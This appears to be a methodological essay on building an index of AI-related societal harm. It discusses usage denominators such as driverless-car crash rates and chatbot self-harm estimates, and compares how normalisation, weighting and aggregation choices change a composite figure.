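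A weakness of such a test is that its designers choose the pictures. If they pick more convincing fakes each year, scores will fall even if people are no worse at judging pictures. They could draw new items at random from posts that fact-checkers have already labelled for a prevalence study, and repeat some of last year's items so that the two years can be compared. To isolate AI's effect, they could ask people who reject a genuine picture why, and count those who say it looks AI-generated.

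Expert indices of press and internet freedom are less directly related to AI. Reporters Without Borders scores each country's press freedom out of 100, using a count of abuses against journalists and an expert questionnaire covering politics, law, the economy, society and safety. Mitali Mukherjee, the Reuters Institute's director, notes that the index is at its lowest in 25 years. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net* scores access to the internet, limits on content and violations of users' rights. Both scores fall when a government jails reporters or blocks websites. Governments may use AI to find the reporters or filter the websites, but the scores do not measure how much AI contributed to the harm.

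### What belongs in the index

Two of these measures are good enough to enter an index now, as annual figures with wide intervals. One is the share of views on public-affairs topics that go to AI-made false posts, shown in the last column of the platform table. It covers both the harm and AI's involvement, and it does not depend on press coverage of AI. To make it comparable over time, researchers need to keep the same keywords and have fact-checkers relabel some of the previous year's posts. They also need random samples from platforms, which only LinkedIn has supplied. Without these samples, there is no independent measure to check the figure against.

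The other measure is the rate at which chatbots and AI summaries fail to challenge falsehoods, published next to the rate for ordinary search results. NewsGuard's audits detected a known change in chatbots: after they gained web search, they refused to answer less often and gave more false answers. An index version should use about 100 claims a year, drop the malicious prompts, which measure misuse, and test in every major language of the country it covers. It needs new claims each time because NPR reports research suggesting that chatbots do much better on a claim once fact-checks of it enter their training data. A fixed list would therefore show improvement that didn't extend to new falsehoods.

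The index should include how often people reject genuine material, alongside the other two measures, once researchers have run the test for a couple of years and know how much the results vary. Only this measure captures the effect on the public, and neither of the others would detect the harm of people doubting what is genuine.

The AI-written share of the web, trust in news, news avoidance and press freedom are useful only as context. If they counted towards the index's headline figure, it could rise without any increase in harm from AI, for example because more restaurants used a chatbot to write their menus or because voters had lost faith in a government.

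## Correcting for how much AI is used

Prevalence samples and chatbot audits have a built-in denominator because researchers decide how many posts or answers to check, but counts of incidents, police complaints and banned accounts have none. If such a count doubles, its compilers need to know whether AI became more dangerous or people used it twice as much.

### Three quantities in one count

A count of recorded harm is the product of three quantities:

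```
recorded harms = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded
```

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations about medicines with a chatbot this year, it gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000, and 2% of these cases reach a database. The database gains 20 records. If it gains 60 next year, people may have held three times as many conversations, the chatbot may have given dangerous advice in three times the share of conversations, or journalists may have become three times as likely to write about it. The number would also triple if use quadrupled, the rate of dangerous advice halved and the rate of reporting rose by half, even though the chatbot had become much safer.

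Santoro (2026) calls correcting for use the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. Dividing the number of recorded harms by the amount of AI use corrects only for growth in use. Comparing the resulting rates for two years also cancels out the share of harms that gets recorded, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, but only if that share stays the same. Journalists' growing interest in AI makes this doubtful for any count based on news reports.

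### Driverless cars, where the denominator exists

Operators of driverless cars in the US must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and they know how far their cars have driven. Waymo publishes its crash rates per mile for five metropolitan areas, where its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
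|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. One or two more Waymo crashes would change the rate noticeably.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas it serves. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars used, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury benchmark, because NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. If Waymo did this by dividing by 0.68, then without the correction the benchmark would be 2.56, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%,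 and the number of injury crashes it estimates its cars avoided would fall from 841 to about 510. Some correction is clearly right, but Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not suit every city.

The benchmark also changes between editions. It was 3.91 in Waymo's previous edition, which ran to March 2026. Most of the change since then comes from San Francisco, where the benchmark fell from 7.25 to 6.71 over the next three months, probably because Waymo's driving had shifted towards quieter streets. A chart of Waymo's percentage advantage could therefore move even if neither Waymo's cars nor human drivers drove any more or less safely.

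Both editions count every mile since the service began, so their rates respond slowly when safety gets worse. Subtracting the earlier from the later gives about 25 injury crashes over 50.7 million miles between April and June 2026, or 0.5 per million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. An index should publish quarterly rates like this one.

### Disputes about the human benchmark

The benchmark covers all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog (2026) called this bar "way too low" in its headline. Waymo responds that the comparison shows how its cars affect road safety as it is now. It agrees that sober, attentive drivers or professional taxi drivers would also make informative benchmarks, but says nobody publishes their crashes and mileage in a form outsiders could check. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although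 crash rates are higher late at night, because the mileage data are annual averages.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared federal reports on automated vehicles with state databases of police-reported crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, over about 50 million driverless miles Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

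The city figures agree less well. IIHS found a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the five cities, at 90%. Streetsblog suggests that IIHS's San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes count as police-reportable. Counting injuries requires less judgement, so an index should use injury crashes where it can.

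Some problems remain whichever benchmark is used. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Reporting rules also change, and Waymo (2025) notes in its release notes that NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order, effective June 2025. In Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, Eric Teoh, lead author of the IIHS study, says current data collection "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

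For the industry as a whole, even the mileage is an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 federal crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them about property damage. They estimated the mileage at 57 million and 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles while the count nearly doubled. They got the 2025 mileage by scaling up Waymo's, assuming that its share of the industry was midway between two estimates, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, so the rate fell in both cases, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

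### Denominators tried elsewhere

Outside road traffic, every available denominator can make a harm rate fall when nobody is any safer.

| Denominator | What it counts | How the rate can fall without any gain in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People active in a week or month | Many people try the product once |
| Messages or conversations | Separate exchanges | The same people chat more often about harmless things |
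| Tokens | Pieces of text that a model reads or writes | Software agents process long files with nobody present |
| Spending | Money paid for AI services | Prices rise, or firms buy more expensive plans |
| Adopting organisations | Firms or agencies that use a tool | More firms buy it and barely use it |
| GitHub stars | Bookmarks on a code-sharing site | A tool becomes fashionable |

Suppose a million people send 20 million messages a week, and 1,000 of the replies are harmful. A year later, the same people send 40 million messages a week and get 1,500 harmful replies. Harm per user has risen by 50%, but harm per message has fallen by 25%. The number of messages is the better denominator if each reply carries its own risk, as with a wrong drug dose. The number of users is better if the harm builds up over months, as with emotional dependence on a chatbot.

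Tokens and spending can both distort a harm rate, although companies already meter them for billing. An agent that rewrites a large program can use more tokens in an afternoon than a distressed teenager uses in a year, so a boom in coding agents would make harm per token fall everywhere. Spending also misses people on free plans and people who run open-weight models on their own machines. If the price of a conversation halved while use doubled, spending would stay flat, and harm per dollar would double even if each conversation were as safe as before.

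Counting adopters doesn't measure how much each one uses AI. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes. The 99% figure can barely rise, even if the software starts to reject ten times as many people.

In health care, Santoro compares three denominators: each output of a model, each clinical decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and each patient encounter in which AI was active. A hospital with 50 bad outcomes, 2 million outputs, 40,000 decisions and 10,000 encounters would have a rate of 25 per million outputs, 1.25 per thousand decisions or 5 per thousand encounters. The decision is the most useful denominator because it is when AI can change a patient's care, and Santoro thinks hospitals could count such decisions if electronic records flagged them. Santoro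 also wants the rates broken down by race, gender and insurance status, since an average can improve while one group's care gets worse.

Deliberate harm is harder still to correct for, because attackers don't report their attempts. As a fallback, an analyst can divide by the number of people fraudsters could reach. In the US, 96% of adults use the internet, and that share has been stable since 2023, so this correction barely changes the trend in fraud. Mengesha and colleagues would prefer even a crude estimate of how many people fraudsters actually target.

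### Classifying pairs of trends

Mengesha and colleagues use imperfect estimates of harm and exposure to make a judgement about direction. The analyst writes a precise question, then works through four steps.

1. Estimate total harm and total exposure in two periods, and grade the evidence. Tier 1 means reading the figure from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. Tier 2 means combining partial sources. Tier 3 means asking experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the estimate falls into Tier 4 and the analyst abstains. The weaker of the two grades sets the confidence in the result.
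2. Compare the growth of harm with the growth of exposure. If harm grew more slowly, harm per unit of exposure fell.
3. Place the pair of trends on a grid.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

4. Test how firmly the case sits in its cell. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor, u. With u = 2, there is a 95% chance that the truth lies between half and twice the estimate.

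The fourth step treats each estimate as log-normal, which suits quantities that must be positive and could be wrong by a multiple:

```
possible value    = estimate × e^(σZ),  with σ = ln(u) / 1.96
exposure trend    = ln(E2 / E1)
harm-per-exposure = ln(H2 / H1) − ln(E2 / E1)
```

H and E are harm and exposure in periods 1 and 2, and Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The software draws many sets of values and counts how often each cell comes up. It labels a draw unclassifiable if either trend is within 0.05 of zero (a change of about 5% or less). It then gives more weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of either trend is in doubt.

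Mengesha and colleagues abstained on three of their five cases: AI-enabled cyberattacks, deepfake investment scams and wrongful arrests after face recognition errors. They classified only driverless cars and chatbot self-harm. For the arrests, they had a few documented cases a year and a federal total of about 60,000 searches, with no way to tell where between those figures the true number lay. Leaving such a gap blank is more honest than filling it with a guess, as most indices would, and it shows a legislature which data to demand.

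However, the framework has no formal method for choosing the uncertainty factors, so analysts rely on judgement. An analyst who is too confident will get a clear answer even when the data are poor.

### The chatbot self-harm estimate

The framework's main example is how often chatbots respond badly to US users with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Incident records measure this poorly. A language model reads each record in the AI Incident Database and assigns it a minimum and a maximum number of harms, and the software adds these up. By this method, the total rose from 2 for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

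Two records account for nearly all of the jump: one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and one about an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. The final digits of the two totals suggest that these two records contributed about 10,000 to 110,000 harms and the other ten only 14 to 25. OpenAI's figure belongs in the denominator rather than the count of harms, because it includes people in distress whether or not the chatbot answered them well. Under its own rule, the software would not report a trend here, because 2024 had fewer than three full matches.

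Mengesha and colleagues therefore use the database total only as a minimum and build their main estimate from other sources. From ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot traffic and the share of its users in the US, they estimate that weekly US chatbot users rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Applying OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users a week to the 2024 average of about 52 million users gives 52 million × 0.15% × 52 weeks, or about 4 million conversations. The same method gives 12 million for 2025. They then assume that chatbots answered badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This produces the totals given earlier of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

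Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell by about 44%, which makes the case "mitigating". With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the weights are 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable. The same method gives driverless cars a 91% mitigating weight, and their crash counts are far more reliable.

The estimate rests on several weak assumptions. OpenAI published the 0.15% in October 2025, but the estimate applies it to all of 2024 and to every company's chatbot. The shares of bad answers come from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, so they probably overstate failures in ordinary ones. However, the framework may exaggerate the uncertainty in the rate, because it draws harm and exposure independently even though the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad answers.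 An error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out of the rate.

Annual totals also hide changes within 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 450,000 harmful conversations a month from January to July and about 120,000 a month from October to December, compared with 200,000 a month in 2024. The annual totals show harm rising by two thirds, but by the end of 2025 it may have been below its 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a spike that reverses within a period. Index designers should use monthly data where they can get them.

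### Six phases, and the deepfake case

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* follows one harm over many years instead of comparing two periods. It borrows the idea of epidemic phases from disease control, where officials often had to act before they had reliable case counts.

| Phase | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, which may only mean that nobody noticed any |
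| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate that controls have not reduced |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and less severely |
| Rare, mitigated | Few and minor incidents under working controls |

To place deepfakes in a phase, the researchers took 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated March 2017 to September 2025. They scaled up the last four months to allow for late reports. For exposure they used GitHub stars on eight tools for swapping faces or cloning voices, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months because old tools fall out of use. Google searches for "deepfake" stood in for media attention. A regression then predicted how many incidents to expect each month:

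```
log(expected) = a + b1 × time + b2 × time² + b3 × searches + log(exposure)
excess        = log(observed) − log(expected)
```

An algorithm that searched for abrupt changes in the average excess found one in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. For the next 43 months, to the end of the data, the excess averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its baseline. The researchers conclude that deepfake harm became endemic without a visible outbreak.

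The broad finding that the excess was low in the early years and higher later held up in the researchers' checks, but the date of the break changed. When they re-ran the analysis to test the half-life of the stars, the break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. When the series is divided more finely, the excess is clearly above its average only from January 2023 and is almost back at that average from February 2025, even though those last months had the most incidents, 13.2 a month. The researchers can't tell whether deepfakes became less dangerous per tool or the stars merely grew faster than the incidents. The "43 months" also describe an average, and a separate method put only 30 of them in its high-risk group.

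The explanation for the date is also shaky. The paper links March 2022 to the release of easy tools such as Roop, but its own appendix credits Roop with a viral explosion in 2023. The denominator has a more basic flaw. A star shows that somebody once liked a tool, not whether they ever used it, and counting stars misses everyone who makes deepfakes with a commercial app.

The researchers argue that such statistics cannot replace expert judgement. When they applied the method to press reports about driverless cars, the phases barely matched those from compulsory reports. Statistics also can't show whether anybody can act on a phase. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, regulators knew which company to call, and Uber stopped its tests. But nobody can recall deepfake software that anonymous users have copied thousands of times. The researchers therefore recommend that panels of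 experts declare the phases, using the statistics as one input.

The panels' care is important because the public wants such declarations. In early 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

### When the total should lead, and when the rate should

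The rate of harm for a given amount of use is suited to decisions about a product, such as when a developer tests a new safeguard, a hospital chooses between two systems or an insurer sets a premium. Decisions about society's resources call for the total amount of harm. For example, a crisis line needs the same number of counsellors for a given number of people in distress, whether those people come from 4 million conversations or 12 million.

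The choice between a total and a rate also depends on what AI replaces. If driverless miles replace human-driven ones, driverless crashes can rise while total injuries fall, so the index should lead with the crash rate relative to human drivers. A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl usually replaces nothing. Dividing the number of such images by all the images AI generated that year would make the problem seem to shrink as people generated more harmless images. The index should therefore report harm to people who never chose to use the system as a total, or as a total per 100,000 residents if the population is changing.

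Most of the harms in a societal index are of this second kind, so its headline figure should track total harm, with the rate beside it wherever a credible denominator exists. The grid's labels also need the total beside them, because "Mitigating" can describe a harm that is large and still growing. Mengesha and colleagues note that a concentrating harm at a high level may be more urgent than an escalating one at a low level. When the total and the rate disagree, the remedy depends on what is driving the total: limits on deployment if it is growth in use, and changes to the product if it is harm per use.

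## Putting harms on one scale, weighting them and adding them up

A headline figure for total harm has to combine fraud complaints, privacy breaches and false posts, which cannot simply be added together. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how to do this. Compilers put the indicators on a common scale (normalisation), decide how much each one counts (weighting) and choose a rule for combining them (aggregation).

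Scaling, weighting and adding up the harms can each change the result, as in this invented example. Last year a country recorded 20,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud and 500 serious privacy breaches, and AI-made false posts received 2.0% of views of public affairs content. This year fraud complaints rose to 36,000, while privacy breaches fell to 350 and the false posts' share of views fell to 1.4%.

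### Normalisation

Three methods are common:

```
ratio to base year:  I = 100 × x / x_base
min-max:             I = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)
z-score:             I = (x − mean) / standard deviation
```

The first divides a figure by its value in a base year, here last year. The second measures where the figure falls between a minimum and a maximum, which compilers can take from past data or set themselves. The third counts how many standard deviations the figure lies above or below its average. In the table, the minimum and maximum are 10,000 and 50,000 for fraud, 300 and 550 for privacy, and 0% and 4% for false posts. Each harm's average equals last year's figure, and the standard deviations are 8,000 for fraud, 75 for privacy and 0.3 percentage points for false posts.

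| Harm | Last year → this year | Ratio to last year | Min-max | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud complaints | 20,000 → 36,000 | 100 → 180 | 25 → 65 | 0 → 2 |
| Privacy breaches | 500 → 350 | 100 → 70 | 80 → 20 | 0 → −2 |
| AI-made false posts, share of views | 2.0% → 1.4% | 100 → 70 | 50 → 35 | 0 → −2 |
| Plain average | | 100 → 106.7 | 51.7 → 40.0 | 0 → −0.7 |

The average rises under the first method and falls under the other two. Min-max scaling turns a 30% fall in privacy breaches into a drop of 60 points, because the compilers chose a narrow range for that harm. Under z-scores, a change counts as large if it is unusual for that harm, so a fall of 0.6 percentage points in the share of false posts cancels out 16,000 extra fraud complaints.

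Both methods also work poorly for a fast-growing subject. A record year can exceed the old maximum, and every new year changes the mean and standard deviation. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, warn that such changes make z-scores hard to compare between editions of an index.

The ratio to a base year is the easiest to explain, since a sub-index of 180 means 80% more harm than in the base year. For rare harms, compilers should use the average of several years as the base, because a rise from 3 cases to 12 would otherwise produce a sub-index of 400. They should also choose the base before they see the data. If this year were the base, last year's sub-indices would be 55.6, 142.9 and 142.9, with an average of 113.8. With the same data, the index would then fall by 12% instead of rising by 6.7%.

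### Combining the sub-indices

With weights w that add up to 1, the usual rules are:

```
arithmetic mean:  w_1 × I_1 + w_2 × I_2 + w_3 × I_3
geometric mean:   I_1^w_1 × I_2^w_2 × I_3^w_3
worst sub-index:  the largest of I_1, I_2 and I_3
```

| Rule | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | (180 + 70 + 70) / 3 | 106.7 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | (180 × 70 × 70)^(1/3) | 95.9 |
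| Arithmetic mean, weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 | 36 + 28 + 28 | 92 |
| Worst sub-index | 180 | 180 |

Arithmetic and geometric means both let improvement on one harm offset worsening on another. The OECD suggests the geometric mean to compilers who want less of this compensation. In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on each. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14. The lower mean is sensible if the scores measure achievement, since a score of 1 is then a serious failure.

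On a harm index, higher scores are worse. The geometric mean would rate a country with one harm at 21 and three at 1 as far safer than a country with all four at 6. It would also fall to zero if a single harm scored zero, whatever the others scored. Compilers who want to limit compensation between harms need a rule that gives extra influence to high scores, such as the quadratic mean, which squares the sub-indices, averages the squares and takes the square root. For the first country it gives 10.5, between the plain average of 6 and the worst sub-index of 21.

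Taking the worst sub-index as the headline, as the AQI does, prevents compensation altogether. But the AQI's breakpoints tie each pollutant's score to its effects on health, whereas a score of 180 on a base-year scale shows only that a harm grew by 80%. A trivial harm that went from two cases to eight would set the headline at 400. The headline also tends to rise as compilers add sub-indices. If every harm stayed at 100 and measurement error had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of three sub-indices would average about 108, and the highest of 15 about 117.

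### Weights as exchange rates

In the equal-weight average, a rise of one point in fraud offsets a fall of one point in privacy harm. One point of fraud is 1% of last year's 20,000 complaints, or 200, and one point of privacy harm is 5 breaches. The index therefore treats one breach as equal to 40 fraud complaints, although nobody decided that it should:

```
complaints per breach = (w_privacy / 500) / (w_fraud / 20,000) = 40
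```

With a weight of 0.2 for fraud and 0.4 for privacy, one privacy breach counts as much as 80 fraud complaints. Equal weights would give the same ratio if there had been only 250 breaches last year. A harm that was rare in the base year therefore counts for more per case, whether or not each case is worse.

The best-known dispute about such exchange rates concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), in which the United Nations Development Programme combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, argues that nobody can assess an index without knowing how much of one dimension it trades for another. In 2010 the HDI switched to a geometric mean so that a high score in one dimension would make up for less of a low score in another. According to Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*,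 this greatly reduced the weight of longevity in poor countries compared with rich ones, and most users won't have realised it. The new formula also valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

In a geometric mean, the trade-off between components depends on their scores. Where the income score is very low, a small gain in income raises the index as much as a large gain in life expectancy. In a harm index built this way, each additional fraud would count for less as fraud grew. With fraud at 180 and privacy harm at 70, a one-point fall in privacy harm would offset a rise of about 2.6 points in fraud.

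Francisco Rodriguez, defending the HDI, replied that the money values implied by the index were irrelevant to it and that calculating them was incorrect. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion, 2010) pointed out that Rodriguez had also criticised the old HDI for its constant trade-offs, a criticism that makes sense only if trade-offs matter. But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the kind of index Ravallion preferred has better trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less plausibly. Compilers of an AI index should therefore check both the exchange rates it implies and the results it produces.

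### Where weights can come from

Most composite indices use equal weights, according to the OECD, as the HDI does for its three dimensions. Even with equal weights, each harm's influence on the index depends on how compilers group the indicators. If the invented country measured fraud by complaints, bank refunds and a victim survey, all at 180, a plain average of all five indicators would be 136 instead of 106.7. Averaging within each harm first, then across harms, keeps the index at 106.7.

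Another option is to ask experts, as a British ranking of drugs did. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes a one-day workshop where a panel scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others. The most harmful drug on each criterion scored 100. The panel set the weights by considering how big the difference between 0 and 100 was on each criterion and how much they cared about it. Among the physical harms to users, deaths related to drug use, for instance from road accidents or HIV, received the highest weight, 100, and the drug's own lethality received 80. The panel then compared groups of criteria in the same way, and harm to others received 54% of the total weight.

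This method, called swing weighting, has the advantage that experts judge a concrete difference instead of a topic's importance in the abstract. Alcohol came first with 72 points, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Harm to others accounted for 46 of alcohol's points. If the weights within each group stayed the same, crack cocaine would overtake alcohol once harm to users had about 69% of the total weight.

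Other panels give mixed support. In *European rating of drug harms*, by van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues, 40 experts from across the EU gave the same three drugs 72, 55 and 50 points. Nutt and Phillips worked on both studies, which used the same method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the United States, 17 experts rated every drug except cannabis as more harmful to users than to others, according to Ohio State University's *US Drug Policy Does Not Align with Experts' Rankings of Drug Harms* (2026).

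Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, call such rankings "fundamentally flawed" because a single measure hides dimensions that nobody can compare. Medical Xpress (2011) reports that Nutt, defending an earlier version, conceded that it was imperfect but called it "good enough to be useful", and noted that every legal classification of a drug already reduces its harms to one point on a scale. That defence is strongest when officials must make a single choice. No law requires governments to classify AI harm as a whole, although governments do have to divide one enforcement budget among many harms.

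An AI index should also avoid mixing total harm with harm per user, as the drug ranking does in alcohol's score. Most of the ranking's criteria for harm to others indirectly reflect how many people use a drug, while many of its criteria for harm to users do not.

Criminal law is one source of ready-made weights. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud) weights each crime by the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines for England and Wales set as the starting point for a first offender. A homicide counts as 5,475 days, a rape 1,825, a robbery 365 and a shoplifting offence 2. The guidelines come from a body that Parliament set up, apply equally to every area and cost nothing to use. The index leaves out crimes that only police or store detectives discover, because more enforcement would otherwise look like more crime. Counts of banned AI accounts can likewise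 rise because of more enforcement rather than more harm.

Between 2002/03 and 2011/12, the number of crimes in the study fell by 37%, but their weighted harm fell by only 21%. Recorded rapes rose by 24%, adding 5.7 million days to the total, while the fall in robberies removed 13 million. The total can therefore fall while one of the most serious crimes rises, even when the weights have a democratic origin. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*, from the University of Cambridge, describes weights for about 700 offences, and an AI index could borrow those for fraud or stalking. Those weights don't help with a wrongly refused benefit or a misinformed electorate, because courts rarely imprison anyone for these harms.

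Health statisticians combine death and illness in one unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). It adds the years of life lost through early death to the years lived in ill health, with each year of ill health multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). The Global Burden of Disease study uses DALYs to compare conditions as different as malaria and back pain. If a suicide shortens a life by 50 years and a year of depression has a weight of 0.4, one suicide counts as much as 125 years of depression. DALYs suit injuries, psychological harm and harm from wrong medical advice, but a stolen pension would count only if the victim's health suffered.

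Money is the natural unit for fraud and property damage. The Genuine Progress Indicator, an alternative to gross domestic product, applies it more widely by subtracting the estimated costs of crime and pollution from the value of consumption. But measuring harm in money gives more weight to people who have more to lose. If a banker loses $100,000 and a pensioner loses $2,000, the banker's loss counts 50 times as much, even if only the pensioner can no longer pay the rent.

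Compilers can also ask the public to weight harms. Sherman and colleagues cite an American survey in which the gravest crime scored more than 300 times as high as the mildest. The OECD mentions an index of environmental problems weighted by public concern, but concern may reflect how urgent or neglected a problem seems. Conjoint analysis, a method from market research, infers weights from choices between whole scenarios. Respondents might choose between a year with 1,000 more voice-clone frauds and a year with 20 more wrongful arrests. This method needs a large sample, and the answers depend on how researchers frame the scenarios, but it measures the exchange rates between harms directly.

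Statistical methods such as principal components analysis set weights according to how indicators vary together. The Product Market Regulation Index used this method before switching to a simpler one. Paruolo and colleagues explain that such weights do not reflect the value judgements in an index's definition and are hard to interpret. In an AI harm index, wrongful arrests could get a lower weight only because they do not rise and fall with fraud.

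The choice among these methods can change rankings. When the OECD reweighted a United Nations index of technological achievement, South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights and second with weights from experts' paired comparisons. The handbook advises having specialists weight the indicators within their own field and ordinary voters weight broad fields against each other. An AI index could let fraud investigators and doctors set the weights within their sub-indices, then use a conjoint survey of the public to weight the sub-indices against each other.

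### Why a weight differs from an indicator's influence

An indicator's weight alone does not determine how strongly it affects the result. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who scores staff by a plain average of publications, teaching and administration. All three scores have the same spread, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The paper measures influence by the squared correlation with the total score, which is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, despite the equal weights.

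Real indices have the same problem. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weights to its themes "Sustainable Use of Resources" and "Sustainable World", but holding the first constant would have reduced the variance of countries' scores by 67%, compared with 9% for the second. In the 2009 HDI, income had three times the weight of school enrolment, but their influence was almost the same because countries that did well on one usually did well on the other.

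Changing the weights used in the calculation may not make each indicator's influence match its stated weight. Paruolo and colleagues tried this on five indices, and for four of them it would have required some negative weights. Negative weights would make no sense in a harm index, because they would count some harm as a benefit.

The most volatile sub-index would tend to dominate changes in an AI harm index. If fraud had a standard deviation of 30 points from year to year, the other two harms had 10 each, and all three varied independently, fraud would account for 82% of the variance in an equally weighted average. That is appropriate if fraud really is that volatile, but not if the swings come from changes in reporting. Compilers should publish each indicator's influence on the index beside its weight and investigate the cause when the two differ widely.

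### Averaging severity grades

MIT's five severity levels form what the OECD calls an ordinal scale, on which any renumbering that keeps the order is equally valid. Suppose last year's three incidents were all level 3, and this year's are levels 2, 2 and 4. The average falls from 3 to 2.7. If the five levels were instead numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, it would rise from 100 to 340.

Short scales also tend to understate the gravest harm. In an earlier study that rated drugs from 0 to 3, the most harmful drug scored just over three times as high as the least harmful. In the 2010 study, which scored them from 0 to 100, it scored about 14 times as high, though changes in the criteria and weights probably contributed. Sherman and colleagues note that Pennsylvania's sentencing commission gives a murder 14 points and a minor misdemeanour 1, so 15 misdemeanours would outweigh a murder. In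 the Cambridge index, outweighing a murder would take more than 5,475 common assaults.

Compilers who have only severity grades should publish the number of incidents at or above each grade. To include the grades in an average, they first have to ask experts or the public how many incidents of one grade are as bad as one incident of the next, more severe grade, and publish the answers.

### Rare catastrophes

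An average handles rare catastrophes badly before and after they happen. If no catastrophe occurred in the base year, a ratio to that year would require dividing by zero. Compilers might instead give the category a score of 0 in years without a catastrophe. If the index's three other harms each scored 100, the average of all four would then be 75, so adding a category in which nothing had happened would appear to cut harm by a quarter.

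Suppose instead that catastrophes count towards a sub-index of deaths, one of four with equal weights. AI incidents usually kill 50 people a year, and then one disaster kills 1,000 more. The sub-index jumps from 100 to 2,100 and, if the other three stay at 100, the headline index rises to 600. A year later deaths return to 50, both indices are back at 100, and newspapers can report that AI harm has fallen by 83%. Sherman and colleagues suggest five-year averages for grave crimes whose numbers fluctuate. Here that would limit the headline index to 200 but keep it there for five years, even without another disaster.

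A public index should therefore leave catastrophes out of its average. It can instead report each one by name when it happens, alongside the failure rates of safeguards.

### The case against a single figure

Some statisticians argue that compilers should stop once they have a good set of indicators, because any weights added to it are arbitrary. A commission led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, quoted by Paruolo and colleagues, made the more precise criticism that compilers usually publish their weights but seldom justify the value judgements in them. In the invented country, people who favour 106.7 and people who favour 92 agree on every underlying number, so no further data could settle whether harm rose.

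Specialists need the separate figures. The police, for example, could not see from a combined figure that fraud had risen by 80%. Other readers can take in three figures almost as quickly as one, though fifteen would be harder.

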